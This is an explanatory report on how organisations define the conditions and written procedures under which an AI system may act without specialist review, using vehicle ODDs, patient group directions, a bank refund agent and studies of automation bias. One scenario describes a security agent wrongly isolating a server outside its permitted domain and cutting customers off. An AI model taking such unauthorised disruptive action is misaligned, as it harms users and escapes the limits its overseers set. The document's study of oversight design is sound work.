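# Defining which tasks an AI system may perform without specialist review

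## What it means to let an AI system work without specialist review

Societies reserve some work for specialists. Eye doctors read photographs of the retina, physicians renew prescriptions, and compliance officers rule on disputed bank charges. AI systems now do parts of this work, often by giving advice that an expert accepts or rejects. In some uses, however, no expert looks at the individual case. The software reads the image or approves the renewal, and the patient's treatment follows from that result.

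The case for letting an AI system work without specialist review depends largely on the limits people set before it starts. They write down the conditions in which it may act and the steps it must follow, and they send every other case to a qualified person. This approach combines two older practices. Engineers of automated vehicles developed a way to state the conditions, and professions that delegate, such as medicine and nursing, developed a way to write the steps for someone who lacks the authority to decide alone.

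*Specialist review* means that a qualified expert checks an individual result and can change it, before or after it takes effect. A monthly chart of error rates is not specialist review, because nobody checks individual results. A doctor who receives a copy of a result but cannot change it is not reviewing it either. *Unsupervised operation* means that the system's result takes effect without specialist review of that case. Other people may still run the equipment, and an auditor may still look at a sample of the results.

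### Who checks, and when

Under the strictest arrangement, a specialist approves each result before anyone acts on it. Errors that the specialist catches harm nobody, but every case takes expert time, and the patient or customer has to wait. The protection also depends on how closely the specialist checks each result. Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, warn of "physicians of the magenta", doctors who come to depend too much on the diagnostic devices they monitor. The phrase comes from aviation, where a magenta line on the cockpit display marks the programmed course.

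A looser arrangement lets the result take effect at once and has a specialist check every case afterwards. It suits reversible actions such as refunds, because a bank can reverse a wrong one the next morning. It does not suit dispensing medication, because the patient may swallow a wrong tablet before the specialist checks the case.

When a specialist reviews only a sample of the results, perhaps five in every hundred, the other ninety-five are unsupervised. Reviewing the sample can show how often the system errs, and so when its operator should stop it, but does not protect people whose cases fell outside the sample.

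Finally, an organisation may have no specialist look at any result, and learn of errors only when somebody complains or reports harm. *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) cites an estimate by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that only 0.5 per cent of incidents involving medical devices are ever reported. The paper adds that the users of an autonomous device are patients, who cannot judge its performance as completely as physicians can. An organisation can also move from one arrangement to another over time. In Utah, for example, a pilot withdraws review of automated prescription renewals in stages.

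The decision to allow work without specialist review matters more for software than for a person because software can handle far more cases. Abramoff and colleagues estimate that a clinician sees 800 to 1,000 different patients a year, and no more than about 30,000 to 40,000 in a career, whereas one validated algorithm could serve hundreds of millions. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a clinician who sees 1,000 patients a year makes about one error a year, while a system that handles ten million cases makes about ten thousand. If those errors share a cause, they may all affect the same kind of patient.

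### A human may still be present

An AI system can work without specialist review even when a person operates it. The first autonomous diagnostic system that the FDA authorised checks for diabetic eye disease, and staff in an ordinary primary-care practice can operate it. An assistant seats the patient, takes the photographs, repeats any that are blurred and passes on the result. No eye doctor sees the images. The assistant can tell that the patient blinked or that the camera has failed, but cannot tell whether a result of "no disease detected" is correct. The reading is therefore unsupervised even though the assistant is present throughout, and it would still be unsupervised if an eye doctor were in the next room but did not open the file.

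Abramoff and colleagues distinguish *assistive* from *autonomous* AI by who makes the medical decision. With assistive AI, a clinician receives the system's indications of abnormality, decides whether disease may be present, and is liable for how the AI performs. With autonomous AI, the system makes the decision and its creator is liable; the user receives an answer, possibly without an explanation of how the system reached it. The lead author has financial ties to Digital Diagnostics, a maker of such systems, and the paper describes how people in the field usually use the two words, not settled law. The distinction is still useful because it separates making the decision from handling the equipment, and whoever sets the boundary has to provide for both. If an assistant takes the photographs, for example, a safe result depends partly on the assistant's training.

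### Conditions: the operational design domain

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, of a driving automation system is the set of operating conditions in which the system, or a single feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions may concern weather, geography, time of day, or the traffic and road features that must be present or absent. The standard definition comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which also sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5).

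*J3016* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that works only inside a geographically defined military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Anyone with a map, a clock and a speedometer can check whether the vehicle is within those limits without judging how good its software is. Much of the appeal of an ODD is that it replaces part of a hard question, whether the system is safe, with an easier one, whether it is operating under the conditions its designers intended.

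Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, call *J3016* the prevalent taxonomy today but find it hard for people outside the field to understand. They cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Most of the criticism concerns the six levels and not the ODD, but the survey figure still matters here because a limit that engineers understand may be unknown to the people who rely on the system.

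The concept of an operational design domain (ODD) is now used beyond cars. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) applies it to automatic trains, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a position paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, applies it to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model in the abstract, because it has too many possible applications, and therefore too many possible hazards, to examine. Once a developer specifies the application and the circumstances of use, an assessor has something definite to assess. For an AI system outside a vehicle, the ODD covers what input the system may receive and for whom, where, and when it may act.

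Khlaaf also uses a driving example to show why stating what a system should achieve is not enough. A designer may require that the vehicle get into the correct lane before a turn, but the vehicle could meet that requirement by cutting in front of a cyclist. The designer therefore adds a safety requirement that the vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. This second rule governs conduct, so a vehicle can break it while well inside its ODD.

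### Steps: the written procedure

Medicine has long had written rules for treating patients whom the rules' author never meets. Under a standing order, a physician signs an instruction once, and nurses carry it out for any patient who meets its criteria, for instance by giving a vaccine. The UK has a statutory version, the patient group direction. NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, describes it as a legal framework under which named, registered health professionals supply or administer a specified medicine to a pre-defined group of patients without a prescription or an instruction from a prescriber.

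Travel clinics give some vaccines under group directions, including those for yellow fever and rabies, according to CQC, the regulator of care providers in England. A nurse checks the traveller against the direction and gives the injection if the traveller qualifies, without a doctor seeing the traveller. The alternative is a patient-specific direction, which a prescriber writes and signs for a particular patient. Both rely on a doctor's judgement, but with a group direction the doctor exercised it months or years earlier, when reviewing the document, rather than on the individual patient.

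A patient group direction has to be detailed because the doctor will not be there when it is used. The UK government's guidance *Patient group directions*, last updated in December 2017, requires a doctor or dentist and a pharmacist to sign each direction. The direction must state the clinical condition it applies to, the patients it excludes, and the dose, maximum total dose, route, frequency and period of treatment. It must also include warnings, follow-up actions and the records that staff must keep for audit, and specify when the professional should seek a doctor's advice and how to refer the patient. Each direction has an end date no more than three years after its authorisation.

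The professional's freedom is deliberately narrow. According to Community Pharmacy Greater Manchester's *Patient Group Directions (PGDs)*, which summarises National Health Service guidance, clinical judgement does not justify supplying a medicine outside the criteria, including those for age and quantity. The professional also may not delegate part of the task to a colleague. A nurse must refer a patient just under the age limit even if she is sure, and right, that the medicine would help. The rule against widening the criteria does not stop her from declining to treat someone who worries her.

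American nurse practitioners, who have more advanced training than other nurses, work under looser rules. Morrell and colleagues explain that some states let them practise independently, while others require a written agreement with a physician that lists their activities, the drugs they may prescribe and how much oversight they need. Arkansas bars controlled substances from such agreements. They propose that the FDA sort autonomous AI products in a similar way. The lowest-risk products would operate independently. The rest would need a protocol with a physician who works at the same practice and specialises in the same field. The protocol would specify which of the product's functions are switched on.

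In support, the authors cite a systematic review which found that independent practice by nurse practitioners widened access to care without lowering its quality. The review's evidence is about nurses, and the authors acknowledge that they are assuming similar benefits from AI. That assumption needs care, because a professional brings more to delegated work than the document contains. Only members of listed, registered professions may work under patient group directions. A nurse will notice that a traveller is too confused to answer the screening questions, even if the direction doesn't mention confusion, whereas software may proceed with whatever answers it receives. A procedure for an AI system therefore has to include things that a direction for nurses could leave out.

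### Putting conditions and steps together

A hypothetical case, the *fee-refund example*, shows how the two halves fit together. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent refund disputed card fees without a compliance officer's review. The agent may refund only fees of up to $50 on personal accounts, and only once per customer in any twelve months. The account must have no fraud flag and no flag marking the customer as vulnerable, for instance after a bereavement. Every other dispute goes to an officer.

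If the bank wrote down only those limits, the agent would have a list of disputes it may take but no instructions for handling them. The limits don't specify whether it must find the fee in the account's records before refunding it, whether it may offer half, or what to do if the customer complains of two fees and the records show one. If the bank instead wrote down the steps (find the fee, confirm the amount, credit it, log the refund) but no conditions for using them, the agent could carry them out flawlessly on a case it shouldn't handle, such as an account that a thief has taken over.

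The *procedure* is the set of written steps, decision rules, limits and stopping conditions that the system must follow within its ODD. The ODD and the procedure together form the *task boundary*, and a case is inside it only if it satisfies both. A case outside the ODD is an *out-of-domain case*, whether or not the system detects it. For example, a dispute over an $80 fee is out-of-domain and easy to detect. A dispute on a business account that the bank's records mislabel as personal is also out-of-domain, but the agent could not detect this from those records.

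Researchers at the University of York require an automated vehicle to operate safely within the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or on its own. *Escalation* means handing a case to a qualified person instead of deciding it. The nurse escalates when she refers a patient to a doctor. A Level 3 vehicle drives itself but relies on a person ready to take over. When it escalates, it alerts that person and keeps driving for at least several seconds, according to iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international edition of *J3016*. A Level 4 vehicle needs no such person on board, but it may still request advice. In one of SAE International's examples, the vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks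 through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells it to proceed. The usefulness of escalation depends on the person who receives the case, and in August 2026 AVSC (2026), an industry consortium, published a common baseline for training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants.

Sometimes nobody is available, or there is no time to ask. The system then needs a *safe fallback*, the state it enters when it can neither continue nor hand over at once. For vehicles the term is *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Some risk remains, since the vehicle may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. A mandatory Chinese standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, in force from July 2027, sets requirements for when and how a vehicle must reach this condition, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory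 national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. In the fee-refund example, the fallback does little harm. If the account records go offline halfway through, the agent pays nothing, marks the dispute as open and tells the customer that an officer will reply. Waiting can do more harm in other cases. For example, a patient whose prescription renewal stalls over a long weekend may run out of medicine.

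*Coverage* is the share of all cases that the system decides itself. *Concordance* is the share of cases in which its decision matches a specialist's. If the bank receives 1,000 disputes in a month and the agent decides 700, coverage is 70 per cent. If officers independently decide the same 700 and agree with the agent on 686, concordance on those cases is 98 per cent. Officers also make mistakes, so agreement does not prove that a decision is correct. Nor does concordance measure how serious the 14 mismatches were.

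Before the bank withdraws review, it needs a *safety case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers sometimes cannot make this argument for the conditions they first had in mind, and the University of York researchers then advise considering further restrictions. The bank might lower its limit from $50 to $25, accept smaller coverage, and leave the larger fees to its officers.

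## Deciding whether a task is suitable

Some tasks cannot have a workable boundary, however carefully people write it. Five tests help an organisation identify these tasks before drafting a boundary. An AI system may still be able to advise on a task that fails, and sometimes a narrower version of the task passes.

### Five tests for a task

The system must have access to the information the decision depends on. The fee-refund example meets this requirement because the bank's records hold the fee, the account type, any earlier refund and any flags. Adjusting treatment in intensive care does not meet it. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes this task as less suitable than radiology or pathology because patients' conditions vary widely and require real-time changes. The paper adds that current AI systems cannot combine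 a patient's history, symptoms and other results as a clinician does.

Experts must also agree on what to do with the information. They agree on travel vaccines, so one patient group direction can cover every eligible traveller. But clinicians probably have no shared protocol for replying to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Raters often judged the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies, yet in real clinics nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent. Some of those edits presumably corrected mistakes, so not all of them are evidence of disagreement about what a correct reply is.

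The third test is whether anyone can check the result against something other than opinion. Hospital records show which patients developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers could therefore test the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of the condition, against 38,455 hospital stays. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. The task passes this test even though the model did badly, because researchers could use the records to find its errors. Deciding how much a bank should pay a customer for distress fails the test, because one officer may offer $20 and another $200, and no record shows which is right.

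A task is suitable only if someone can catch or undo an error before it does harm. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers can reverse an AI agent's bad change to a code repository but cannot take back a command it has sent to an industrial chemical process. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, ranks twelve kinds of action largely by how reversible they are. It rates drafting a memo as fully reversible, notifying a customer as hard to reverse, and releasing a wire transfer as irreversible.

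Finally, the system or its operators must be able to recognise exceptions. COBIx, an AI tool that reads colon and rectal biopsy slides, begins with a quality check. According to Jia and colleagues, the check excludes tissue from other parts of the gut, samples with too little tissue, and slides that are folded or out of focus, and a pathologist reads those instead. Unusual prostate cancers are harder to recognise as exceptions. Jia and colleagues cite studies in which a screening tool missed variants such as foamy gland carcinoma. Those slides were the right kind of input, so a quality check like COBIx's would not have excluded them. A confidence score helps only partly, because neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

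A task may be suitable for AI to perform without specialist review only when it gives certain results. COBIx sorts biopsies into one normal and four abnormal categories. Jia and colleagues propose that it report some normal biopsies without a pathologist, and that a pathologist make the final decision on abnormal ones, which range from trivial changes to cancer. Since 30 to 40 per cent of these biopsies are normal, COBIx could not report much more than 40 per cent of them without review.

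### What a system can do and what it may do

Once a task passes, the organisation still has to decide how much freedom to give the system. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil make that decision separately from assessing the software's abilities, using two five-step scales, one for capability (C1 to C5) and one for permission (A1 to A5).

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permission: what it may do |
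|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Carry out one bounded task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Advise, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan, use software tools and complete a task that people define | Act under supervision, with approval or a way to reverse or limit the damage |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
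| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Make decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

Assessors first rate the system's capability, which limits the level they can assign, so a C3 system can receive at most A3. They then consider whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if it isn't, choose a lower level. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the application.

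ExxonMobil applied this to an AI assistant for oil and gas fields, where engineers review about 20,000 free-text reports a year. The assistant searches databases and operating procedures, reads equipment drawings, follows sensor data and calculates equipment sizes. Its developers rated it C3, but the company allowed it only to advise (A2), so an engineer has a chance to reject a bad recommendation. Nobody could verify its outputs against an independent source of truth, and interpreting the reports took engineering knowledge that nobody had written down. Users also could not undo most physical actions, such as installing wrongly sized equipment down a well.

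A second ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is more capable (C4), and the company gave it more freedom (A3) because people can compare its results with the original data and reverse its repairs. The company withheld A4 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. Both examples come from the authors' employer, and the paper leaves a wider evaluation to future work. They illustrate how to assign a level, but are not evidence that the assigned levels prevent accidents.

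The scales also fit narrow medical systems awkwardly. A program that only recognises patterns rates C1, which limits it to A1, the level at which the person who called the system can correct its mistakes. But the assistant who photographs a patient's retina cannot correct the mistakes of the program that reads the image. The permission scale combines how broad the work is with whether anyone approves it, and a retinal reader does narrow work without a specialist's approval.

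*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) rates autonomy and agency on separate scales. The autonomy scale runs from a person commanding each step (L1) to a person only monitoring (L5). The agency scale describes what the system can reach and change. At L1 it works only on supplied material, at L2 it can also use safe local tools, and at L3 it can read outside sources. At L4 it can make changes that are easy to reverse, and at L5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final filings.

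Safin and Balta argue that designers cannot set a system's autonomy and reach independently. The more a system works alone, the fewer of its errors people correct, so its reach has to be limited to what it can handle reliably. Legal duties of human oversight are another reason to narrow it. Safin and Balta also treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it, since a manager's signature does not make a payment easier to recover. However, a designer can make an action easier to reverse by having the system write a provisional record that takes effect later. In the fee-refund example, the agent might post each refund as pending until the next morning.

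One paper describes a public body that uses AI to sort incoming documents and email them to the responsible unit. At first, an expert approved each email. As the classifier improved and misdirected fewer documents, the designers dropped that step and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. They considered the emails reversible enough, partly because recipients could notice a mistake. The paper does not state how rare misrouting had to become.

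In 2020, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak published an earlier graded model with five levels of autonomy for medical AI. According to *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary from a Harvard programme, the model is based on risk and starts from how autonomously a system is *intended* to work. That makes it closer to ExxonMobil's permission scale than to its capability scale. More recently, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* pairs each level with a "clinical operating domain", which is much like an ODD.

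Some scholars object to full automation, the top level of any such scale. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, oppose it in medicine because software lacks the self-awareness needed to bear responsibility. Regulators can suspend or reprogram a system after an accident, but Verdicchio and Perin hold that the duties belong to the people who design, make and use it. Naming a responsible person for each unsupervised system would meet part of this objection, but not their demand that people also keep meaningful control over what the system does.

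### When review is worth its cost

Whether to keep specialist review is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that review catches, *H* the average harm per error in dollars, and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. Review prevents harm worth *e* × *r* × *H* per case on average, so it is worth its cost when

*e* × *r* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose the refund agent makes an error in 1 per cent of cases, officers catch half of its errors, each error causes $50 of harm, and a review costs $4. Review then prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × $50 = $0.25 of harm per case, far less than the $4 cost. This result depends largely on the $50 limit on refunds, which caps the harm from each error. Even if officers caught every error, review would not pay for itself unless the agent made errors in more than 8 per cent of cases.

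Suppose a different task has an error rate of only 0.5 per cent, but each error does $2,000 of harm. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors at the same $4 a case, review prevents 0.005 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $6 of harm per case, so it is worth keeping. Review stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls to *c* / (*r* × *H*), which here is about 0.33 per cent. The public body that sorted documents could have calculated its threshold this way, although it takes careful testing to show that a system's error rate is below such a low threshold.

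The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. In the second task, they correct errors in 0.3 per cent of all cases. If they also wrongly overturned 0.3 per cent of correct results, and those mistakes did as much harm as the errors they corrected, the benefit of review would almost disappear.

### How many errors reviewers catch

*r* is usually the least certain number in the calculation, but it can be high. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a fall of about 88 per cent. A clinician who was at the appointment can compare the note with what was said, but omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice what is missing.

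Reviewers can also do much worse when an AI system's recommendation is wrong, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez describes, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

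If the second calculation above used those figures, review would be harder to justify. With *r* at 19.8 per cent, it prevents about $2 of harm per case and no longer covers its $4 cost. At 45.5 per cent, it prevents $4.55, slightly more than it costs. But the experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than in systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

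Reviewers may also miss what the system misses. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, also described by Sánchez, median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with AI prompts. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

Training does not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. In a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given advice containing planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations from the AI do not reliably help either and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It adds that people defer to the AI more when its output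 is harder to check.

Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may explain why AI support helps in some tasks and not others. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that the software has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial of 50 physicians working through written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, review is weakest where the result is hardest to verify, and limiting a system to giving advice, as ExxonMobil did, protects people less than it appears to.

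Reviewers' skill may also decline once they start working with AI. Before their clinics adopted AI, nineteen endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, but an organisation that relies on review should measure *r* more than once.

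Hsu and colleagues describe how an organisation can check whether reviewers examine an agent's proposals. It can record how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, and can occasionally insert a harmless but wrong one to see whether they catch it. If the logs show that people approve proposals without examining them, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as handling the whole task itself, even if its settings require a person to approve each action.

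### What the average hides

An average can hide rare, severe harm. In the second task, suppose that 999 errors in every 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average is still about $2,000, but half of it comes from the one severe error. A pilot of 10,000 cases would produce about 50 errors, with a 95 per cent chance that none were severe. If none were, the organisation would estimate *H* at $1,000, conclude that review prevents only $3 of harm per case, and withdraw a $4 review that was worth keeping.

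The calculation also treats a hundred scattered errors the same as a hundred errors with one cause. But if a faulty update to the bank's records causes a hundred errors in one morning, they may overwhelm the staff who have to correct them. Hsu and colleagues warn that when many agents run on one platform, a single compromised tool or overly broad access permission can affect all of them at once.

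Reviewers who look at one case at a time may not see such a pattern. About 88 per cent of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, yet hospitals used it routinely without recognising how poorly it performed. A second AI system may be no better at detecting the pattern, since *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that errors can be correlated when one AI system evaluates another. However, when errors share a cause, reviewing even a small sample can be more valuable than the formula suggests, because finding one error may lead staff to all the others.

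Finally, the people who are harmed may have had no say in the decision. The bank saves the $4, while a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses loses the fee. If the bank counts only its own losses, that error looks profitable. A commercial algorithm that selected US patients for extra care had a related flaw. An audit by Obermeyer and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, found that the algorithm used past spending as a measure of illness. Because less is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, it selected too few of them. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An organisation deciding whether to drop review should therefore value each error by the loss to the person affected, and repeat the calculation for each group that may bear more than its share of the losses.

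## Specifying the conditions in which the system may act

The ODD is the half of the task boundary that states the conditions in which the system may act. A good ODD lets a person or a program decide whether any given case falls within it without asking the author what a word means.

### From attributes to a written ODD

The author begins by listing *attributes*, features of a case or its surroundings that affect how well the system performs or how much harm an error does. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for healthcare, advises authors to work from what staff do in practice rather than what they are supposed to do, and to consider emergencies and maintenance as well as ordinary days. One suggested method, hierarchical task analysis, breaks a goal into smaller goals until each is a simple step. The author can then ask what information each step needs.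 In the fee-refund example, an author who watched the bank's officers might learn that they look up both holders of a joint account before paying a refund, although this isn't in any manual.

Each attribute then needs permitted values, either a range or a list. The wording has to settle edge cases. If it is unclear whether a $50 limit applies to each fee or to the whole dispute, it is also unclear whether the system may act when a customer disputes two $40 fees at once.

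Some operating conditions are acceptable separately but not together. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish the *taxonomy* of an operational design domain, meaning its attributes and their ranges, from its *ontology*, meaning how the attributes affect one another. For example, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. They consider some ranges fairly evident but say that relationships involving processes as complex as weather are almost impossible to define in advance.

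For every attribute, the author also names the sensor, record or person that will let the system observe it in use. Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for AI agents in finance that labels each important entry by its source. The source may be a measurement, the software's actual settings, a signed document or a named owner's statement, and an entry with no source is labelled as such. These labels expose conflicts, such as when a policy gives an agent read-only access but its login also lets it change records.

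Finally, the author decides what the system does when it cannot determine a value. The obvious choice is to escalate, but the system could instead continue with fewer permissions. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes an ODD for AI agents that defend computer networks. If information about planned changes to the network is missing or out of date, the agent may still recommend a response but may no longer carry it out. The author must also distinguish "unknown" from "no", because a blank field for a customer's vulnerability may mean either that nobody asked or that somebody asked and found nothing.

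### The refund agent's ODD

Suppose the bank's first draft let its agent refund "routine card fees of up to $50 on personal accounts, once per customer in twelve months, unless the account has a fraud flag or the customer is in distress". This draft has three faults.

The agent has only the customer's messages and the bank's records, so it cannot observe distress. A recently bereaved customer may write one calm sentence. The bank therefore uses the vulnerability flag, which the agent can read, as the condition instead of distress. However, a vulnerable customer who has told nobody at the bank has no flag, so the agent will treat that case as inside the ODD.

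Two officers may also read "routine" differently, one as a dispute over a common type of fee and the other as a dispute from a customer who has not complained before. To find such words, the bank can give two officers the draft and the same fifty past disputes, and ask each to mark separately which ones meet the conditions. If they disagree about eight, the bank can use those eight to identify which words to replace. Here, the bank replaces "routine" with a list of three fee types.

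The third fault is that the draft does not cover combinations of circumstances that arise with joint accounts. If one holder receives a refund in March and the other disputes a new fee in June, the draft allows the account a second refund within a year because the second holder has had none. More seriously, one holder may have a vulnerability flag because the bank suspects that the other controls their money. If the suspected holder files the dispute, the agent finds no flag on that person's record.

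The corrected ODD has six attributes:

| Attribute | Permitted values | Where the agent looks | When the value is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee type | Late-payment, cash-withdrawal or foreign-transaction fee on a card | Fee code in the transaction record | The code is missing or obsolete |
| Fee amount | $50 or less in total for the dispute | Amounts the bank charged, not the customer's figures | The record shows no amount |
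| Account type | Personal, with one or two holders | Account register | The field is blank |
| Earlier refunds | None to this customer in the past twelve months | Refund log | The log covers less than twelve months |
| Fraud flag | Set to "no" | Fraud system | The last update is more than an hour old |
| Vulnerability flag | Set to "no" | Customer record | The field is blank |

The bank also forbids one combination, a joint account whose other holder has had a refund in the past twelve months or has a vulnerability flag. If any value is unknown, including one for the other holder, the agent escalates the dispute.

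### When the ODD does not mention a condition

Ten attributes with four possible values each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which is more than any author can examine. The operational design domain (ODD) therefore needs a default rule that either forbids or allows anything unlisted.

If anything unlisted is forbidden, an omission means that officers receive cases the agent could have handled. When they notice many similar ones, they can propose adding them to the ODD. If anything unlisted is allowed, an omission makes the system less safe, and the first sign of it may be a harmed customer. The stricter rule is therefore better where errors can't be undone, while the looser rule suits varied work that is easy to correct. For example, an agent that drafts internal memos might need only a short list of forbidden topics, whereas a list of every permitted topic would be long and would still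 block useful work.

The stricter rule works well for unlisted values of a listed attribute. If the bank introduces a new type of card fee, the agent escalates disputes about it until somebody adds its code. The rule cannot work for unlisted attributes. Every case has features that the ODD doesn't mention, such as the customer's height, so the rule would forbid every refund.

An important attribute that nobody thought of can therefore cause harm under either rule. In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent detects that large numbers of files are being renamed on a critical server. It concludes that the cause is ransomware, malicious software that locks files for payment, and cuts the server off. But the renaming is part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service. Kang and colleagues classify the agent's action as outside the ODD, which did not include the migration, but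 an agent that didn't know about the migration could not have reached the same conclusion.

For platforms on which a bank's staff build their own agents, Hsu and colleagues want software to enforce the stricter rule for actions by making any class of action outside a stated set unavailable, instead of relying on a policy that prohibits it. Each agent's profile also lists permitted and prohibited classes. These two lists can cover every class of action because the scheme has only twelve. Two lists of conditions are more likely to leave gaps. For example, Kang and colleagues' sample ODD authorises action on non-production machines and forbids it on customer-facing services, but does not cover a production server that only employees use. Their formal definition settles such cases by treating the ODD as a set of authorised combinations, so any combination not in the set is outside the ODD.

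### Standard lists for vehicles and aircraft

Developers of automated vehicles can take the attributes of their operational design domain (ODD) from an existing standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503, sets requirements for a hierarchy of operating conditions and for the format of an ODD that uses it. Shakeri (2024), of the German Aerospace Center, shows the top of such a hierarchy: scenery, which includes zones and junctions; environmental conditions, which include weather and light; and dynamic elements. A developer works down from these headings to specific values. The standard applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, since a Level 5 vehicle has an unlimited ODD.

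ISO 34503 drew on *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), known as PAS 1883, from the British standards body BSI. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025 and replaced it with *PAS 1883:2025* (2025). The new edition is guidance on applying ISO 34503. It adds examples and omits the material that the international standard had superseded.

The ISO standard excludes both requirements for monitoring the attributes and basic procedures for testing them. A developer can therefore follow its format and still have no reliable way to tell whether a condition holds when the vehicle is on the road.

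The attributes also depend on the kind of vehicle. Wiesbrock simplifies a six-layer road model for automatic trains because the clearance gauge, the space close to the track that must stay free, matters most. A railway ODD can describe a route as a series of sections, each with a length, curvature and direction, and locate every signal by its distance along the track.

In aviation, a learned model is often one component of a larger system, and the two need separate descriptions. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the idea of an ODD to any AI-based system and, by extension, to any *AI/ML constituent*, a part of the system that contains a learned model. Aviation engineers therefore distinguish the *operational domain* of the whole system from the ODD of the constituent. For example, a collision-avoidance system might have an operational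 domain described by altitude and type of airspace, while its neural network needs an ODD that describes the network's inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft. A faulty sensor could send the network a distance outside its ODD even while the aircraft is in permitted airspace.

The refund agent has the same two levels. A dispute may satisfy all six rows of the table even if the customer wrote in a language that the agent's model reads poorly. The bank therefore needs another short list of conditions for the model, covering at least the language and length of messages.

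### Other kinds of AI system

Weather and junctions don't help describe the conditions in which a chatbot or a banking agent may act. Khlaaf proposes five categories for AI systems in general. The first is the application, such as law or human health. The second is the people involved, from users to those whose data trained the model, and it includes nine roles for a "human in the loop", such as correcting outputs or providing accountability. The third, the *vector*, covers the parts of a system through which harm may arise or spread, including its sensors, training data and user interface. The fourth covers characteristics that need protection from discrimination, such as age and disability, and the fifth covers the organisation's assets, such as data and money.

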